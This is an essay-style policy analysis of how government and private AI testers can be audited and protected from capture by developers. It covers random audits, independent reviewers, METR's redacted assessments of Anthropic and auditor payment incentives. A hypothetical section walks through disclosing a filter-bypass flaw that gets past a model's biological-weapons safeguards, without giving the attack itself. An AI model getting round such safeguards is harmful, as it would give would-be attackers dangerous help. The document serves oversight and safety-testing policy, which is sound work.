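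An auditor of AI testing would pick finished tests at random, including unpublished ones, and compare each one's plan, logs, drafts and messages from the developer. A small sample would be enough. If testers had softened 10 of 40 reports, an auditor who picked eight would have a 92 per cent chance of drawing at least one softened report. Britain and the United States may not need a new law for this, because AISI and the US centre both belong to government departments that the national auditors already examine. The auditors would need security clearance and a technical expert, much as the National Audit Office needed Sir Andrew Park.

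Measuring outcomes could arguably rank higher, since Australia's shrinking tax gap is the only evidence, though weak, that a safeguard changed what companies paid. An AI tester could report how many serious flaws it found, how many the developer fixed before release, and how many were discovered later that its tests should have caught. It should grade each flaw's severity before it knows whether the developer will fix it, so that it can't improve its record by calling unfixed flaws minor.

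Independent review of a test would work like Park's review of a settlement. Someone with no stake in the developer would read the whole file and say whether the published report was a fair account of it. The reviewer should get a random selection of tests, plus every test in which the developer asked for changes. European courts are a poor substitute, because a developer may sue over a harsh decision but has no reason to sue over a lenient one.

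To separate contact from decisions, the engineers who talk to the developer every day would write up their findings, and colleagues who have never dealt with the developer would decide the grade and the wording. The developer has to know from the start that the engineers cannot promise a particular grade or wording, or the tester will repeat HMRC's mistake with Goldman Sachs. The engineers should also be able to record a disagreement, since they will often understand the flaw better than the people grading it.

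Publication ranks low among the safeguards because Australia's lists have not clearly shamed companies into paying, and the Dutch summaries give too little detail to show whether a tax was miscalculated. Publication could do more in AI testing, because a hospital that learns of a weak safeguard can delay buying the model, while an ordinary taxpayer can do little after learning that a company underpaid.

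Confidentiality agreements are not enough to protect confidential information, since Peter Collins signed three and still shared what he learned. A tester could also keep half its questions off the developer's systems. If the next model scored 80 per cent on the questions the developer might have seen and 55 per cent on equally hard ones it had not, someone had probably trained the model on the first set. Waiting periods for staff who move to a developer are harder to judge, because the tax programmes offer no real evidence on whether they work and because they would put off some good recruits.

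### A flaw found two weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 June. On 1 June a public tester finds a trick that gets past the model's filters on biological weapons in 45 of 50 attempts. A reasonable procedure, with illustrative dates, might run as follows:

| Date | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | A second tester repeats the attack and saves the logs | Nothing |
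| 2 June | The tester informs the developer's safety and security leads, its own decision panel and the government's biosecurity specialists | Nothing |
| 5 June | The developer replies in writing that it will repair the flaw, delay the release or go ahead, and why | Nothing |
| 11 June | The testers attack the repaired version, and the panel grades the flaw as fixed, reduced or open | Nothing |
| 12 June | If the flaw is open, the panel writes to the developer's board and the responsible minister | Nothing |
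| 15 June | The developer releases the model or holds it back | If it releases the model, a one-page notice giving the grade |
| By 13 September | The tester finishes its report and an outside reviewer checks the omissions | The report and the reviewer's opinion |

The panel controls the grade and the wording. The developer decides whether to release the model, unless a law lets someone block the release. If the developer mentions the test in its system card, it also has to give the panel's grade. If the developer pulls out partway through, the notice also records that.

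The panel should decide before the retest what counts as fixed. Even if none of 50 new attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be nearly 6 per cent, and a cleverer attacker might succeed more often. For a flaw that could help someone build a weapon, 50 attempts are probably too few.

The tester may withhold the wording of the attack, biological details, classified information and genuine trade secrets, such as how the filter works. It may not withhold that the test took place, when it took place, what access the tester had, the general kind of harm, the grade, or whether the developer asked for changes to the report. If naming the kind of harm would lead attackers to the flaw, the tester can call it just "a serious flaw" in the notice for the first two weeks.

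The reviewer should work for neither the tester nor the developer, and might be someone the national auditor appoints for a fixed term. The reviewer compares the full report with the published one and says publicly whether the omissions would change a reader's conclusion. If the developer has called something a trade secret without good reason, the reviewer can order the tester to publish it. Ministers can overrule the reviewer on national security grounds, but only in writing, and the public learns that they did so. Without this last rule, the procedure would guard against pressure from developers but not from politicians.

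### What readers learned from METR's redactions

Something close to the reviewer's statement already exists. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

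Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

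Readers can therefore tell how much of the claim they must take on trust. The published benchmark analysis supports some speed-up. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The rest of the case for "about twice" depends heavily on documents the public cannot see. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

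A reader still cannot tell whether the redactions were justified. Anything that would help a rival move faster is also commercially valuable, so the same redaction might protect the public, Anthropic's profits or both. METR could report Anthropic's reason for the redactions but could not overrule them.

METR's access was most useful for comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the public version, released in August, described the company's research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers of that version alone would not have known how close the estimate was. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated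 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Readers should be a little careful when an evaluator reports that nothing important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. But METR itself judged what was important, and some interesting supporting details had been removed. Any company could also have left during the process without the public finding out, so the report would have looked the same if a fifth developer had joined and quit after a bad result.

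METR was unusually frank about why it accepted these terms. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, which affected the design of the process and how hard it fought redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but these choices are a mild form of the leniency one would expect from a tester that needs the companies to invite it back.

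METR's task has also varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed it redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

### Would publication end cooperation?

One objection to publishing the flaws a tester finds is that the developer could refuse to share its next model. HMRC defends tax secrecy with a similar argument. In the earlier repeated game, honest cooperation was worth 3 per round to the developer. Suppose bad publicity reduces this to 2.6, and the developer would still get 2.5 per round after a break with the tester. It will then cooperate only if its discount factor is at least 0.96, which means caring about the next release almost as much as this one. If a legal backstop reduces the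 payoff after a break from 2.5 to 1, a discount factor of 0.6 is enough. The objection is therefore serious for AISI and the US centre, but much less so for the EU AI Office.

METR's experience suggests that publicity may harm developers less than this. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of its argument and its use of a staff survey. Three months later METR's staff began work inside the company. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Four developers also took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* without a right to approve it. But Anthropic promotes itself as a careful company, so it is more likely than most to accept public criticism, and all four developers could have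 withdrawn from the report without the public being told.

Developers have their own reasons to stay in voluntary testing. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) suggested that voluntary vetting could spare them a popular backlash and perhaps "more onerous, formal requirements". This incentive works only while a stricter law is a real possibility. Testers in different countries could also agree to publish the same minimum notice, so that a developer gains nothing by favouring whichever publishes less.

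The worry about dangerous details is easier to address, because customers need to know how serious a flaw is, not the words that trigger it. But attackers can learn even from a vague notice that a flaw exists. How long to delay the notice should depend on whether the delay helps. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day, so a short delay would have done its users almost no harm. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the people who have to defend against it need the warning early.

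### Proposals for government testing

Most current proposals are about checking developers more closely. They offer less on how to check the officials, which is largely what the tax evidence is about.

| Proposal | What it would add from the list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Separate assessors; published criteria for trusted partners | The assessors depend on the government whose testing they assess |
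| Continuous supervision | Access to files and staff; comparison between developers | Constant, confidential contact encourages capture |
| Amodei's outline | Legal backstop; incident reports; evaluators inside companies | Some important findings may reach only evaluators or regulators |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Independent review; redacted reports; waiting periods; a body to check auditors | The two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible |
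| Ball's certified auditors | Private reviewers licensed by government | They would at first check developers against their own plans |

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while federal agencies keep the final decision. The centres do not rely on developers' money, because their contracts restrict outside work. But they already work for the Department of War, which includes the NSA, so they would be better protected against pressure from an AI company than from a president who wanted a particular answer.

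The same proposal would have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, so a rejected organisation could see what it had to improve. Someone would still have to compare the developers' proposed lists with the approved ones to check whether officials applied the criteria evenly.

Continuous supervision goes further. Bank supervisors can demand documents, attend meetings and question staff throughout the year, and some researchers want the same for AI. A supervisor would normally check how a developer manages its risks, then investigate if something looked wrong. This suits AI because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

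AI testing also gives a few officials wide discretion and access to a great deal of secret information, which makes capture more likely. Bank supervisors have several remedies, including moving staff to another bank at least every five years, making them wait before joining a bank they supervised, and examining the same issue at several banks at once. The last would be especially useful in AI, because if one team tested the same safeguard at every developer, unusual leniency toward one of them would stand out. The IRS could not easily make this comparison.

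In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a law with risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block both a model's release and a company's internal use of it, but would have to follow a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a law would supply the legal backstop that AISI and the US centre lack, and the predictability missing from the June directive against Anthropic's own models.

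The outline goes beyond Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for developers to publish summaries of their tests and regular risk reports, and to engage at least one independent evaluator. A proposal from the head of a leading developer warrants some suspicion because expensive compulsory tests could keep out smaller rivals, as Stigler would have predicted. Much depends on who writes the thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) complained that OpenAI's proposal was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk or who would assess it.

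### Private auditors and who pays them

Of the five proposals, *Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to including every safeguard on the list. It recommends that private auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms and observe waiting periods when they move to or from a developer. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Each conclusion would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already assess developers and might gain business from the scheme.

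*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed private certifiers under government oversight, with protection from some lawsuits for developers that opt in. In a June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, Ball argued that private bodies could pay experts more, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad than an American agency could. Ball conceded that these bodies would at first mostly check whether developers followed their own safety plans, but argued that nobody else yet knew how to write better ones. That may be right, but a developer with a weak plan could still pass. Ball also disclosed an affiliation with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, and a forthcoming job at OpenAI.

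An auditor paid by the company it audits has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor has five clients, each worth £50 million over the next five years. A harsh report on one client carries a 40 per cent chance of losing that client, an expected loss of £20 million. A lenient report costs nothing unless someone exposes it, in which case the auditor loses all five clients, worth £250 million. Leniency is then more profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 8 per cent.

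*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes addressing this with an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. On the figures above, it would have to recheck about one audit in twelve if it always recognised a lenient audit, and about one in six if it recognised only half of them. Alternatively, a public body could choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that the auditor would lose no income by writing a harsh report. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and Anthropic already says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

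The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, whereas a certifier may lose only its reputation. But an insurer whose payout is capped at £1 billion has little reason to care whether an accident would do £2 billion or £200 billion of damage, and the largest possible harms are the main reason for testing these models.

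Congress is also considering private auditors. A piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a profession of its own. *The Auditor* (thesythesis.ai) describes another bill, the Great American AI Act, under which auditors licensed through NIST would examine developers twice a year. The programme would receive $100 million a year in public money. *The Auditor* adds that every qualified examiner either came from a developer or could work for one. Strict waiting periods would shrink this small pool further, so they would probably have to apply first to the people who sign the reports and later to junior staff.
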